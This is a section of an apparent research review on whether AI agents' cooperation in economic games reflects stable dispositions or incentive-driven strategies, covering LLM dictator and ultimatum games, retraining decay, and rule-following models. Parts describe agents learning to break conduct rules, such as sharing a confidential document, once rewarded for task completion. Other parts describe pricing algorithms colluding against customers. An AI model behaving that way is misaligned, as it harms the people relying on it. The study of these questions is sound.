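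Telling GPT-4o to be purely self-interested had surprisingly little effect. It still proposed equal splits 85 percent of the time and shared after 97 percent of investments. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite in trust games with late 2023 and early 2024 versions of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard. Asking for a selfish or unselfish player changed the results more than switching chatbots did, and all three chatbots were less generous than people when told to be selfish. Ou and colleagues explained the rules and corrected mistakes before play began, which may have helped the chatbots follow the instruction.

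Turning a game into a story can change its rules. Chan and colleagues had people and a language model write everyday versions of the dictator and ultimatum games. Only 29 percent of the model's scenarios for these games passed a check of structure and coherence. The writers also struggled to explain why a proposer would lose money after a rejection, so Chan and colleagues let the proposer keep its share.

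This version, known as the impunity game, helps separate motives because the responder can refuse the money but cannot punish the proposer. A proposer who offers more in this game than in a dictator game has no financial reason to do so, and may dislike having its offer refused.

### A selfish and a moral GPT-4o

The "rational" and "moral" agents in the table are versions of GPT-4o, each fine-tuned on 400 worked examples of sequential prisoner's dilemmas. In the rational agent's examples, the player maximises its own expected points. In the moral agent's examples, the player gives equal weight to its expected points and to the points it would get if its partner followed the same strategy. The second consideration is loosely based on Kant's idea that people should act on rules they could want everyone to follow.

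To summarise each agent's choices, the researchers fitted the Fehr–Schmidt formula with an added weight κ for this Kantian concern:

The agent's utility is (1 − κ) × own expected points + κ × points if the partner used the same strategy − α × expected shortfall − β × expected lead.

| Estimated weight | People | GPT-4o | "Rational" agent | "Moral" agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α, dislike of having less | 0.16 | 0.04 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
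| β, dislike of having more | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| κ, Kantian concern | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.41 |

The training examples implied that all three weights should be zero for the rational agent, and zero, zero and 0.5 for the moral agent. Fine-tuning moved the moral agent's κ most of the way to its target. The rational agent's β fell by almost two thirds, but its κ moved away from zero. The researchers treat the weights as a summary of behaviour and do not claim to have measured the model's real preferences.

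The estimates can still predict what each agent would do in a dictator game. If an agent is equally likely to be dictator or recipient, and its partner uses the same strategy, giving points away doesn't change its average across the two roles. Kantian concern therefore gives the agent no reason to share, but it does reduce the weight on the agent's own points, so the agent should give half when β exceeds (1 − κ)/2. This threshold is 0.47 for GPT-4o, 0.41 for the rational agent and 0.30 for the moral agent. Given their estimated β, GPT-4o and the moral agent should share equally and the rational agent should keep everything. Running the game would test whether the fitted weights predict behavior in a new situation.

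The rational agent's equal offers in the ultimatum game seem to contradict its training. It proposed an equal split every time, in all six versions. But it also had a low opinion of its chances with an unequal one. When the alternative was 60–40, it estimated on average that half of responders would accept, so proposing it was worth

0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 10 = 35 points,

compared with 50 for the equal split. At 85–15, it put acceptance at 31 percent, which made the unequal split worth about 33 points. An equal split was the selfish choice in every version, given the agent's average stated beliefs.

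Its offers are therefore no evidence that a concern for fairness survived the training. They don't establish that the agent was calculating either, since the original GPT-4o proposed equal splits almost as often and the habit may have remained. The agent's beliefs about people were also wrong, as people accepted unequal splits 81 to 96 percent of the time. A simple follow-up is to tell the agent that 90 percent of responders accept. A selfish proposer should then switch to the unequal split, which is worth 55 points even at 60–40. Taking away the responder's right to reject would be a stronger test.

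The agent's behaviour as a responder is harder to reconcile with self-interest. It rejected every 85–15 split, taking 10 points when it could have had 15, and it rejected 86 percent of the 80–20 splits. Its beliefs about others can't explain this, because nobody moves after the responder.

A dislike of having less than the proposer could explain the rejections. If α is the weight on that dislike, accepting 25 points when the proposer gets 75 is worth 25 − 50α, so a responder should prefer the 10 points from rejecting if α exceeds 0.3. At 70–30, the threshold is 0.5. The rational agent rejected 76 percent of the 75–25 splits and only 4 percent of the 70–30 splits, which would fit an α between 0.3 and 0.5. But the estimate of α from all the games together was about zero, so a single set of weights describes this agent poorly.

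The training also transferred unevenly. The rational agent never cooperated as the second player in the prisoner's dilemma, the game it was trained on, yet it shared after 55 percent of investments in the trust game. In a version without cues about the agent's identity, it shared after 9 percent. The moral agent rejected about half of the unequal ultimatum offers, although a Kantian player accepts any offer, according to the study's account of the theory.

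### Giving and wanting to look fair

Even in a dictator game, a player may give because it wants to look fair to the recipient, to the experimenter or to itself, rather than out of concern for the recipient. Experimenters have developed several ways to separate these motives in people.

Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) gave dictators an exit option. A dictator with $10 to divide could instead take $9 and leave, and the recipient would never learn that there had been a choice. A dictator who cared only about money would do better to stay and keep all $10, and one who wanted the recipient to have money could stay, keep the same $9 and give the recipient $1. Capraro and colleagues report that some dictators left anyway. Those dictators may have wanted to avoid disappointing someone who expected a gift.

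Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) tested whether dictators still choose fairly when they can avoid knowing how their choice affects the recipient. The dictator gets $6 from option A and $5 from option B. In the open version, the recipient gets $1 from A and $5 from B. In the hidden version, the recipient's two amounts are equally likely to be as in the open version or swapped, and the dictator can find out for free. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, a dictator who chooses B in the open version must have a β above 0.2, because A is worth 6 − 5β to them and B is worth 5. Anyone with such a β does better by looking before choosing. Many dictators chose not to look and took the $6, which suggests that some apparently fair choices are made only because the dictator can't avoid knowing the consequences.

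In the double-blind procedure of Hoffman and colleagues (1994), neither the recipient nor the experimenter could tell which dictator had given what. Dictators gave much less than they did under ordinary procedures. Cox and colleagues used similar precautions with their kings.

Changing the available options can also have a large effect on giving. Capraro and colleagues describe an experiment by John List in which dictators had $10, recipients had $5, and about 70 percent of dictators gave something. When dictators could also take $1 from the recipient, the most common choice became giving nothing, although only 20 percent took the dollar. A fixed concern for the final amounts cannot explain why adding an option that most people didn't want changed what they gave.

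Neither Affonso nor the fine-tuning study used these designs, but they would be easy to adapt to language-model agents. To test the exit option, a model would divide 100 tokens and could then take 90 and end the task before anyone contacted the recipient. In a control condition, the recipient would not learn where any tokens came from, whether or not the model took the exit. If the model leaves only when the recipient would otherwise know who made the decision, it is probably protecting its image.

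To test how a model handles hidden consequences, researchers could give it a tool that reveals the recipient's payoffs at no cost. Some models may use every tool simply because it is available, so researchers should also offer one that reveals something irrelevant. A model that uses both tools equally often has shown no particular interest in the recipient.

Double-blind giving is the hardest to reproduce. A program could add up the gifts from many copies of a model and show researchers only the total, but the model would have to believe this was happening. It may doubt this for the same reasons it may doubt a notice of privacy.

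### Whether hypothetical money matters

One objection to all these results is that a language model loses nothing by giving away hypothetical money, and GPT-4o's responses to higher stakes support it. GPT-4o proposed equal splits in 96 percent of games when a point was worth 50 cents, 98 percent when it was worth $50, and 94 percent when it was worth $5,000. At the highest stakes, it rejected 36 percent of the 85–15 splits, taking an imaginary $50,000 instead of $75,000, which few people would do with real money.

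The objection that models are indifferent to hypothetical money is weaker for those whose choices follow the stated amounts. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) asked language models to choose between a certain sum and a gamble. Models that reasoned before answering tended to maximise expected gains even when not prompted to. One of them, Qwen3-4B, switched from the certain sum to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble became worth more on average. If a model like this gave money away in a dictator game, such indifference would be a poor explanation.

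Researchers can check whether a model values the payoffs by first having it choose between amounts for itself when nobody else is affected. If it picks the smaller amount half the time, it isn't giving up anything it values when it shares. A difference between its offers in the ultimatum and dictator games is also some evidence that the stated payoffs influence it, since an agent indifferent to them would have no reason to avoid rejection. Equal splits in both games are ambiguous, because an agent that values fairness and one that doesn't value the payoffs could both produce them.

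Giving would be more of a sacrifice if the resource affected the model's own task. For example, two agents could each have a report to finish and have to divide a shared allowance of computing time. Less time would make a report measurably worse. The experimenter would first confirm that the model tries to get more time when working alone. Reinforcement-learning agents avoid much of this problem, because their payoffs in the game can be the same reward that shaped their behaviour in training.

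Deployed agents often divide money that belongs to someone else. An agent negotiating for a customer is generous at the customer's expense if it gives away half the surplus, and may be doing its job if it keeps all of it for the customer. The prompt for a dictator game should therefore specify who owns the money and whether the owner has left the decision to the agent.

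## Further training after cooperation stops paying

An agent that shares its tokens in a dictator game may stop sharing if it is trained further and rewarded only for the tokens it keeps. How long it keeps sharing depends on several things besides its values, one of which can be shown with a very simple learner.

### The basic decay

Suppose that an agent repeatedly chooses whether to help a partner who cannot repay it. Helping costs the agent c points, and refusing costs nothing. The agent helps with probability

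p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)),

the logistic function of a single adjustable number θ. At θ = 0 it helps half the time, and p approaches 1 as θ grows.

The agent's average reward is −cp. A policy-gradient method adjusts θ in whichever direction raises the average reward, by an amount proportional to the slope. Since p changes with θ at the rate p(1 − p), each step at learning rate α changes θ by about

−αc·p(1 − p).

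Let o be the agent's odds of helping at the start, p/(1 − p). Adding up the steps, the time it takes p to fall to one half is

(o − 1/o + 2 ln o)/(αc).

An agent takes about 13/(αc) steps if it starts at p = 0.9, 108/(αc) if it starts at 0.99, and 1,013/(αc) if it starts at 0.999. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a cost of 1 point, these are roughly 130, 1,080 and 10,100 steps. Yet the last two agents would have looked almost the same to someone watching them before the change.

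The decay is slow near p = 1 because the agent rarely refuses to help. In practice, it learns by comparing the reward from each choice with its average reward. An agent that nearly always helps gets close to its average reward when it helps, so it learns little from those rounds. At p = 0.99, 99 percent of the average change in θ comes from the 1 percent of rounds in which the agent refuses. Slow decay can therefore result from a saturated policy, one with p close to 1, rather than from the agent valuing cooperation.

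Long training has the same effect. If helping earned the agent a net gain of g points during training, the same equation applies with g in place of −c. An agent that starts at p = 0.5 and trains for T steps then takes Tg/c steps to return to p = 0.5 after the incentive is removed. Ten times as much training therefore makes cooperation last ten times as long, even though θ is the agent's only parameter.

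The equation also implies that removing the reward for cooperation is not enough to make cooperation decay. If helping does not leave the agent worse off, c is zero and θ has no average tendency to fall, so an agent that keeps helping after the rewards stop has passed a very easy test.

If the agent also receives an internal reward of v points whenever it helps, the average change in θ becomes α(v − c)·p(1 − p). When v is larger than c, helping does not decay, however long training continues.

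### An internal model of the reward

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, trained agents with and without such an internal reward, then removed the outside reward. Their agent moves around a small grid with obstacles and a green square. It loses 0.045 points for each step forward and receives 0.4 points from a simulated caregiver for reaching the square, so it gains points overall if it gets there in eight forward steps or fewer. The caregiver leaves after 6,000 episodes, and moving forward then only loses the agent points. The performance of the agent without the internal reward quickly fell to zero.

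The other learner had a second neural network, which learned to predict the caregiver's reward from the agent's situation and action. Once the caregiver left, these predictions replaced the missing reward. The agent kept reaching the square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed.

The internal model also helped agents adapt to harder grids. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents on grids with one obstacle and then moved them to grids with five. Agents that kept learning from the internal model did better than copies with frozen weights, and not significantly better or worse than agents that kept learning from the caregiver's real rewards.

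In a second task, the agent could help another player reach the square by moving a boulder that blocked the way. The caregiver rewarded the agent when the other player arrived, and this time left after 2,400 episodes. The ordinary learner stopped helping, while the learner with the internal model continued to clear the path in new layouts.

This is good evidence that an internal reward can sustain helping, but weaker evidence that training on rewards creates one. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner built the internal model into the agent, decided when it would take over, and trained it only on rewards stored while the caregiver was present. If the model had also been trained on the period afterwards, it would have learned to predict no reward, and the helping would probably have faded. The learning algorithm therefore always had a reward for helping, as it did in the agents whose designers added concern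 for others to their reward.

Further training can reduce an agent's helping if its internal model is inaccurate. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the model on a twelfth of the data, the agent's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but the agent reached the square less and less often. It had learned to travel in loops that the model wrongly scored as rewarding. An experimenter should therefore measure what happens to the partner and not rely on the agent's internal reward.

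Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare their internal model to the reward models that developers train on human ratings and then use to train language models. But a developer's reward model is separate from the language model. If the next round of training uses a different reward, the old one no longer has any influence unless the language model has acquired something like it.

### Counting past rewards

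An agent can also resist change because it remembers its earlier rewards. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, calculate how long this resistance lasts. Their model concerns rules of conduct, not cooperation between agents. In each situation, the agent either completes a task or obeys a rule that forbids it, such as a rule against sharing a confidential document, and no partner reciprocates or retaliates. The model is relevant to cooperation only because training may reward either obeying a rule or helping for a while and then stop.

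The agent keeps two counts for each situation: n, the number of times it has been there, and k, the number of those times that the environment rewarded completing the task. If it starts with no leaning either way, it completes the task with probability

(k + 1)/(n + 2).

This rule chooses each action in proportion to how often it is rewarded, instead of always choosing the action with the better record. Brennan and colleagues derive this behavior from a model of selection in which all copies of an agent face the same uncertain situation and those that choose wrongly leave no successors. If completing the task is right 80 percent of the time, a population that always completes it dies out the first time that choice is wrong. The population grows fastest when 80 percent of the copies complete the task and 20 percent do not.

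Suppose that people reward the agent for obeying a rule n times in a row. The agent then enters a training environment that rewards only completed tasks. After m exposures there, it breaks the rule with probability

(m + 1)/(n + m + 2),

which reaches one half when m equals n. Reversing the behaviour therefore takes as many contrary exposures as there were supporting ones. The logistic learner above gave the same result when the gain and the cost were equal, although it keeps no record of the past.

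The first violation comes much sooner. By the m-th exposure, the chance of breaking the rule is roughly m/n, and these chances add up to about m²/(2n). The probability of no violation so far is then about e^(−m²/(2n)), which falls to one half at

m = √(2n ln 2).

| Earlier rewards for obeying | Exposures until the agent breaks the rule half the time | Median exposures until the first violation |
|---|---|---|
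| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

Some violations would occur even without further training, because the agent never becomes completely certain. If it stopped learning after 1,000 rewards for obeying, it would break the rule an average of once in 1,002 decisions. The median wait for a violation would be about 695 exposures, compared with 37 when training continues, and the new rewards account for most of that difference. If 100 copies act at once while training continues, the median wait until any of them breaks the rule drops from 37 exposures to four. The time until cooperation falls by half is therefore the wrong measure for a developer who needs to avoid even one violation.

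A designer can produce similar resistance without training. Brennan and colleagues give an example in which the agent starts as though it had seen 10,000 rewards for obeying. After it sees 100 real rewards, reversal takes about 10,100 contrary exposures, and the median first violation comes after 119 of them. The same agent would be very slow to correct a mistaken rule.

Forgetting removes most of this protection. Brennan and colleagues consider an agent that moves its probability of obeying a rule a tenth of the way towards the latest outcome after each exposure. After seven contrary exposures, it breaks the rule at least half the time, however long people have rewarded it for obeying, because 0.9⁷ is less than 0.5. The median first violation comes within five contrary exposures. Such an agent keeps a learned rule only if it regularly returns to an environment that rewards obeying it.

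### Networks with and without replay

Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks in a simulated environment with 144 situations. In 60 of them, people never reward completing the task. The networks first trained for 20,000 rounds with human rewards, about 139 per situation. They then trained for 3,000 rounds in which only completing the task earned a reward, about 21 per situation.

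Some networks learned to predict which action the environment would reward, and acted on the predicted frequencies. Others used REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, to maximise their own reward. Networks of each type trained either on the latest observation alone or on samples from their whole history (replay). The table covers the 60 situations in which people never reward completing the task.

| Learner | Memory | Chance of breaking the rule after task-only training |
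|---|---|---|
| Counting rule | Whole record | 13% |
| Network that predicts rewards | Replay of whole history | 12% |
| Network that predicts rewards | Latest observation | Over 99% |
| Network that maximises its reward | Replay of whole history | About 0% |
| Network that maximises its reward | Latest observation | 100% |

Replay accounted for nearly all of the difference, but it also changes what the test measures. By the end, the environment had rewarded obeying in about 139 of 160 exposures to each of these situations, or 87 percent. A network that replays its whole history is therefore still training mostly on data in which obeying is rewarded, even though the environment no longer rewards it. The reward-maximising network with replay kept to the rule for the same reason that it had learned it.

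The length of the replayed record also affected how quickly the predicting network responded to the new rewards. Brennan and colleagues estimated a time scale of 154 exposures per situation with full replay, and 8 when replay covered only the latest 2,000 rounds. Without replay, networks of this type changed within about five exposures at all four learning rates they tried.

Replay also preserves unwanted behaviour. The predicting network with replay, first trained for 2,000 rounds on the task alone, still broke the rule about 10 percent of the time after 20,000 rounds with human rewards.

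The logistic calculation does not fully describe the reward-maximising network without replay, which had become almost certain to obey but reversed after about ten exposures per situation. One likely reason is that a single set of weights controls its behaviour in all 144 situations. It was probably less certain in some of them, and what it learned there could spread to the others. The speed at which a saturated policy decays may therefore differ between networks, which makes that speed even harder to interpret on its own.

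### Payoffs that change while the incentive stays

Payoffs may also change during training without making cooperation unprofitable. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) studies this in agents that reward and penalise one another. In its method, DRIVE, agents report their rewards to their neighbours and transfer the differences. In a prisoner's dilemma, this swaps the payoff for exploiting a partner with the payoff for being exploited. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting on a cooperator then yields 0 instead of 5, and cooperating with a defector yields 5 instead of 0, so cooperation is the better choice whatever the partner does.

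Altmann and colleagues tested four schedules for changing the payoffs over 4,000 training periods. In one, the payoffs grew steadily to about five times their original size, and in another they shrank towards zero. The order of the payoffs stayed the same, so the game remained a dilemma. DRIVE's transfers grow and shrink with the payoffs, and the agents kept cooperating under both schedules. Under a third, which repeatedly brought the differences between payoffs close to zero, cooperation dipped but recovered each time.

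An earlier method called MATE, in which agents send each other a fixed payment of 1 point, did much worse. Its failure under growing payoffs resembles incentive removal. A payment of 1 is just large enough to support cooperation at the original payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3. Once the payoffs have tripled, halfway through the schedule, defecting on a cooperator starts to earn more than cooperating, even after the payments. But loss of the incentive can't be the whole explanation, because cooperation under MATE also declined when the payoffs shrank and the fixed payment should have been more than sufficient.

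DRIVE's success is evidence that an incentive can adapt to changing payoffs, but the agents kept exchanging rewards throughout these experiments, so it doesn't show that cooperation outlasts the incentive. Altmann and colleagues note that if all agents stop the exchange, they become ordinary independent learners and mutual defection becomes possible again. Switching off the exchange once cooperation is stable, then timing any decline as training continues, would turn their set-up into a test of whether cooperation persists.

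### Partial tests on language models

A full test on language models would first train a model to cooperate and then train the same model on selfish reward. Piche and colleagues did something close to the second step when they trained initially cooperative models on their own payoffs and saw them become greedy. That cooperation came from the models' earlier training, so the incentives that originally produced it are unknown. In the two games about splitting items, however, Qwen models first earned more than greedy play would bring and then fell back to that level. If the training had stopped early, researchers could have concluded that selfish training increased cooperation.

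Piche and colleagues also ran a version of the first phase, training some agents on the sum of both players' rewards in the coin-splitting game with messages. These agents averaged 49.9 points a round with each other, close to the maximum, while agents trained on their own reward averaged 27.5. When the researchers paired the two types, the cooperative agents earned 17.5 points and the selfish ones 50.6. The cooperative agents had not learned to protect themselves from selfish partners.

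The missing step is to continue training these cooperators on their own reward. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment, which teaches reciprocity, would be a useful comparison because they punish greed. In repeated games between copies of the same agent, selfish training should erode cooperation sooner in the first group, where no agent punishes the first to become greedy. Cooperation among the Advantage Alignment agents may last longer simply because it still earns them more reward. Single-round games would remove that incentive for both groups, so any remaining difference in how quickly cooperation erodes would need another explanation. The version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on moral examples could be a third starting point.

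Brennan and colleagues propose a similar experiment on rules of conduct but have not yet run it. They would train an open-weight model on human judgments of conduct and then on task completion alone, and repeat this in the opposite order. They would vary the length of each phase and compare training with and without replay. They would also raise the value of the task beyond anything in training, to test whether a large enough reward makes the model break a rule it has learned.

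In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) studied how developers' ordinary training changes cooperation by comparing three stages of seven model families: the pretrained model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and a version trained further on preferences or rewards. When the models could see a long history of past rounds, both later stages cooperated less on average than the pretrained stage in all six games with two choices. In the symmetric ones, the later stages' cooperation also fell more steeply, on average, as players had to give up more to cooperate.

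Greater sensitivity to payoffs after further training fits the strategic view. But the developers did not train these models on selfish reward in social dilemmas, so the comparison cannot show what that reward would do. The difference between the two later stages changed when Liu and colleagues moved from one-shot decisions to repeated play. Single games may therefore miss some effects of training, and a researcher who retrains a cooperative model should test it in both settings.

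### Controls for a continued-training test

Exploration needs the most care because of saturation. The simplest precaution is to compare agents that start with the same probability of cooperating. Another is to choose the agent's action by coin toss during the selfish phase and have the agent learn from the result, without correcting for how the action was chosen. In the logistic example, θ then falls by a constant αc/4 per step if the agent compares each reward with the average under the coin toss. The time to reach one half becomes about 9/(αc) from p = 0.9 and 18/(αc) from p = 0.99, a twofold difference instead of an eightfold one.

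The comparison agent should have an equally strong habit that helps nobody. Researchers could reward it for an act that loses it c points, train it for as long as the cooperative agent and to the same probability of acting, and then stop the reward for both. If helping outlasts the useless habit, neither saturation nor the length of training explains the difference. The partners should also follow fixed strategies, because the pressure to stop cooperating would otherwise change as they learned. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating loses 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector.

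Replay in the selfish phase should exclude data from the cooperative phase. If a developer keeps that data to prevent forgetting, training a second group of agents without it would show how much of the persistence comes from the old rewards.

Language-model training often includes a penalty for moving away from the earlier policy, and this can preserve cooperation indefinitely. Brennan and colleagues give the standard formula for the best policy under such a penalty when there are two actions. For the helping agent, it multiplies the old odds of helping by

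e^(−c/η),

where η is the weight on the penalty. If the agent used to help 99 percent of the time and c and η are both 1, it settles at about 97 percent however long training continues. With η = 0.2 it settles at 40 percent. A plateau of this kind measures the penalty, so researchers should include a condition with η set to zero.

The speed of relearning can help show whether an agent retains more than its current probability of cooperating, which the decay alone cannot show. After cooperation has collapsed, the experimenter restores the original incentive and compares the agent with a newcomer that starts from the same probability. The logistic learner retains only its current p, so it should relearn as fast as the newcomer. An agent that counts rewards should relearn more slowly, because each new reward is a small part of a long record. After 1,000 rewards for obeying a rule and 1,000 for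 breaking it, a counting agent that receives ten more for obeying still breaks the rule 49.8 percent of the time, whereas a newcomer that receives ten would break it 8 percent of the time.

An agent that relearns to cooperate faster than a newcomer learns to has kept something from its earlier training that its behaviour no longer showed. It may have kept a tendency to value the partner's welfare, or only a skill, such as noticing when a boulder is in someone's way. To tell these apart, researchers could first teach the newcomer the same skill in a task where it moves boulders for its own benefit. If the former cooperator still learns to help faster than the newcomer, the skill alone does not explain the difference.

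## Telling partner-conditional policies from dispositions

Retraining shows how long cooperation lasts, but reveals little about what the agent was responding to while it cooperated. Researchers can learn more by changing the agent's partner, by forcing one player to deviate and recording how the other reacts, or by examining activity inside the agent's network.

### Agents that treat partners differently

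Advantage Alignment, the method that Piche and colleagues used to restore cooperation in language models, ties an agent's treatment of its partner to how the match has gone. Let A_t be the agent's advantage in round t, meaning how much more reward it collected from that round onwards than in comparison matches. Let B_t be the same quantity for its partner. Training reinforces the agent's move in round t in proportion to

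A_t + βγB_t(γA_{t−1} + γ²A_{t−2} + …),

where γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the second term. The sum in brackets tracks how well the agent has done so far, and its sign determines whether training favours or discourages moves that help the partner.

In the first round the sum is empty, so the agent learns to cooperate then only if doing so brings it more reward later. In the last round, the formula still favours helping a partner after a good match. Last-round cooperation by these agents would therefore not prove that their cooperation persists without an incentive, because training may have rewarded it directly.

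Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B agents from eight random seeds and tested them with several partners. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with a partner programmed to always cooperate. Against a partner that always defected, they lost the first round and then defected. The table shows average points per round in the coin-splitting game described earlier and in a similar game without messages, where players divide items that they may value differently.

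| Partner | Items: agent | Items: partner | Coins: agent | Coins: partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the agent | 109.8 | 109.8 | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| A cooperator | 134.0 | 102.7 | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| A greedy player | 82.0 | 86.5 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The agents protected themselves well. In the item game, a greedy player left an unconditional cooperator with only 68.3 points and took 141.7.

Most of the apparent exploitation of cooperators in the second row probably came from failed runs. Two of the eight runs in each splitting game had ended in greedy play. If those two agents treated cooperators as fully greedy players do, the averages imply that the other six earned about 131 points in the item game and left the cooperator 114. In the coin game, they would have earned 43 and left it 44.

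A strategic agent that knew its partner would never retaliate would take everything. The six successful agents apparently did not take everything, but if they never defected first, they could not have known whether their partner would retaliate. Researchers could remove that doubt by giving the agent a match history in which it had been greedy for several rounds and the partner had cooperated anyway. A strategic agent should stay greedy, while one that returns cooperation for cooperation should stop.

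### Partners and games from outside training

Piche and colleagues always paired agents from the same seed, so nobody knows whether agents from different runs would cooperate with each other. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a way to measure this. They trained several pairs that differed only in their random seed, then had agents from every run play with partners from every other run. If D is the average total reward of pairs that trained together and O is the average for the mixed pairs, the proportional loss is

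(D − O)/D.

In laser tag, where players score by hitting each other with a beam, the loss ranged from 34 percent on the smallest map to 72 percent on the largest. In a game where agents only collected apples, the loss was 0.3 percent, presumably because they had no need to coordinate. Two agents may therefore do worse together because their habits don't fit, even if neither has become less willing to cooperate. Lanctot and colleagues reduced the losses in laser tag to between 5.5 and 15 percent by training agents against mixtures of other policies.

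The same test would suit the Advantage Alignment agents. Eight runs allow 56 pairings of agents from different runs, which could be tested without further training. If the agents still cooperated, each would have learned a rule that works beyond its own training run.

Melting Pot, a benchmark for reinforcement-learning agents, introduced tests with unfamiliar partners in games that mix shared and conflicting interests. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to language models and reported the results of a 2024 contest. Concordia is a text simulation in which a game master decides what happens when agents act. The scenarios included merchants haggling over prices and workers deciding whether to strike.

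Twenty-five teams submitted agents, all running on the same 9-billion-parameter model, Gemma 2. The teams wrote only the code around the model. The final evaluation used 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen. In some scenarios, copies of the submitted agent outnumbered the unfamiliar players, while in others a single copy joined a group made up mostly of unfamiliar players.

The agents averaged 0.43 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). Only five did significantly better than a simple baseline agent designed to act rationally. Agents typically lost 10 to 20 percentage points in scenarios that called for skills such as persuasion or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several contestants also reported much higher scores on their development scenarios, which suggests they had fitted their agents to those scenarios.

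The contest mainly measured skill at finding deals that also benefit the agent. Smith and colleagues chose scenarios in which an agent could reach its own goal only through mutual gains, so a selfish agent that understood the situation could do as well as an altruistic one. A low score could also come from a weak model, since some agents lost track of their task. Researchers could look for a cooperative disposition by adding partners who benefit from help but cannot return it.

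### Forcing a price cut

Economists have used forced deviations to study pricing algorithms. Two sellers that both keep their prices high are cooperating with each other at their customers' expense. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied Q-learning agents acting as sellers. In the two-seller version, each agent repeatedly chooses one of 15 prices and sees only the prices that both charged in the previous period. Each unit costs 1 to supply. Competition leads to a price of about 1.47, while the sellers' joint profit is highest at about 1.93.

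The market's demand formula implies that each seller earns about 0.22 a period at the competitive price and 0.34 if both charge 1.93. A seller can earn 0.41 by charging 1.66 while its rival charges 1.93. The threshold formula for repeated games, (T − R)/(T − P), then gives about 0.39, well below the agents' discount factor of 0.95. The threat of a return to competitive prices could therefore easily keep prices high.

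Calvano and colleagues studied agents that learned to charge high prices without communicating. When the researchers forced one agent to cut its price for a single period, its rival cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. The researchers interpreted the rival's cut as punishment, which would make the agents' cooperation a conditional strategy.

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of agents, freezing their policies before the test. The pairs charged 1.78 on average, about two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the most profitable one. When one seller was forced to cut its price, its rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and 1,006 pairs returned to their earlier prices. The seller that cut its price gained an average of 0.035 at first and lost 0.208 afterwards, and the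 cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs.

If these agents learned a general rule for punishing price cuts, they should be able to use it with any rival. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) had already tested this in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, using a similar market with 20 prices. During training, the sellers' profits rose 70 to 87 percent of the way from the competitive level to the joint maximum. When the researchers stopped the learning and paired agents from runs that differed only in random seed, profits fell to the competitive level on average. Profits became fairly high again when the agents resumed learning, but only after a long time.

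Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found a similar collapse. Prices rose only 13 percent of the way from the competitive level to the most profitable one when agents were matched with partners from other runs, compared with 67 percent for pairs that had trained together. Prices fell just as far when both agents came from pairs that had settled on the same price. The agents had probably learned how to return to that price with one particular partner.

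Eschenbaum and colleagues then let each agent see only its own previous price. In some versions of the market, these agents also learned to charge high prices, and they continued to do so with new rivals. They could not have been punishing rivals' price cuts, because they could not see them. By contrast, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that collusion that depends on punishment requires more patience when sellers can't reliably detect price cuts, because they can't credibly threaten to punish them.

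The high prices in this restricted version probably came from a habit that did not depend on the rival. An agent with such a habit would pass a test with new partners, just as one with a cooperative disposition would. But these agents had learned only to price one product, and their behaviour gives no reason to think they would help a partner in another game.

### Whether the rival's price cut is punishment

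Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also forced sellers to raise their prices to the level that maximises joint profit. The rival still cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, much as it did after an undercut. This is a strange response to a move that benefits the rival, and it suggests that the agents were reacting to unfamiliar prices in general. It does not rule out a punishment rule, because such a rule can respond to any departure from an established price.

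The return to high prices is also weak evidence of punishment. Two frozen policies determine what follows each of the 225 possible pairs of prices, so play must eventually settle on one pair of prices or repeat a cycle. For 914 of the pairs of trained agents, every starting point led to the same result. Even agents with randomly filled tables returned to their earlier prices after 70 percent of forced cuts, compared with 99 percent for trained agents. These results don't rule out punishment, because a rule that punishes and then forgives could also lead back to high prices from every starting point.

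A better test is whether any plan, however long, would earn more than continuing to cooperate. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best plan against each frozen partner. It increased profit by an average of 17.5 percent, and only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already following such a plan. In five pairs trained with a method closer to Calvano and colleagues', the average gain was still 10.4 percent. Retaliation made a single price cut unprofitable, but a seller could profit from a longer series of deviations.

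These agents therefore don't fit the strategic view very well. They had not learned to choose the most profitable actions even with their own partners. When they faced a seller playing Grim that began by cooperating, 77 percent undercut it within four periods and permanently lost its cooperation. With a discount factor of 0.95, a strategic agent that understood this opponent would have kept its price high. The undercutting could have been a reaction to unfamiliar starting prices, so it is stronger evidence of poor generalisation than of selfishness.

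The evidence of deterrence is better for the language models that Piche and colleagues trained. A learner came to cooperate with a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, even though it could have adopted any plan that brought more reward. A learner can miss an opportunity that an exact calculation would find, but this experiment covers many more possible deviations than a single forced cut does.

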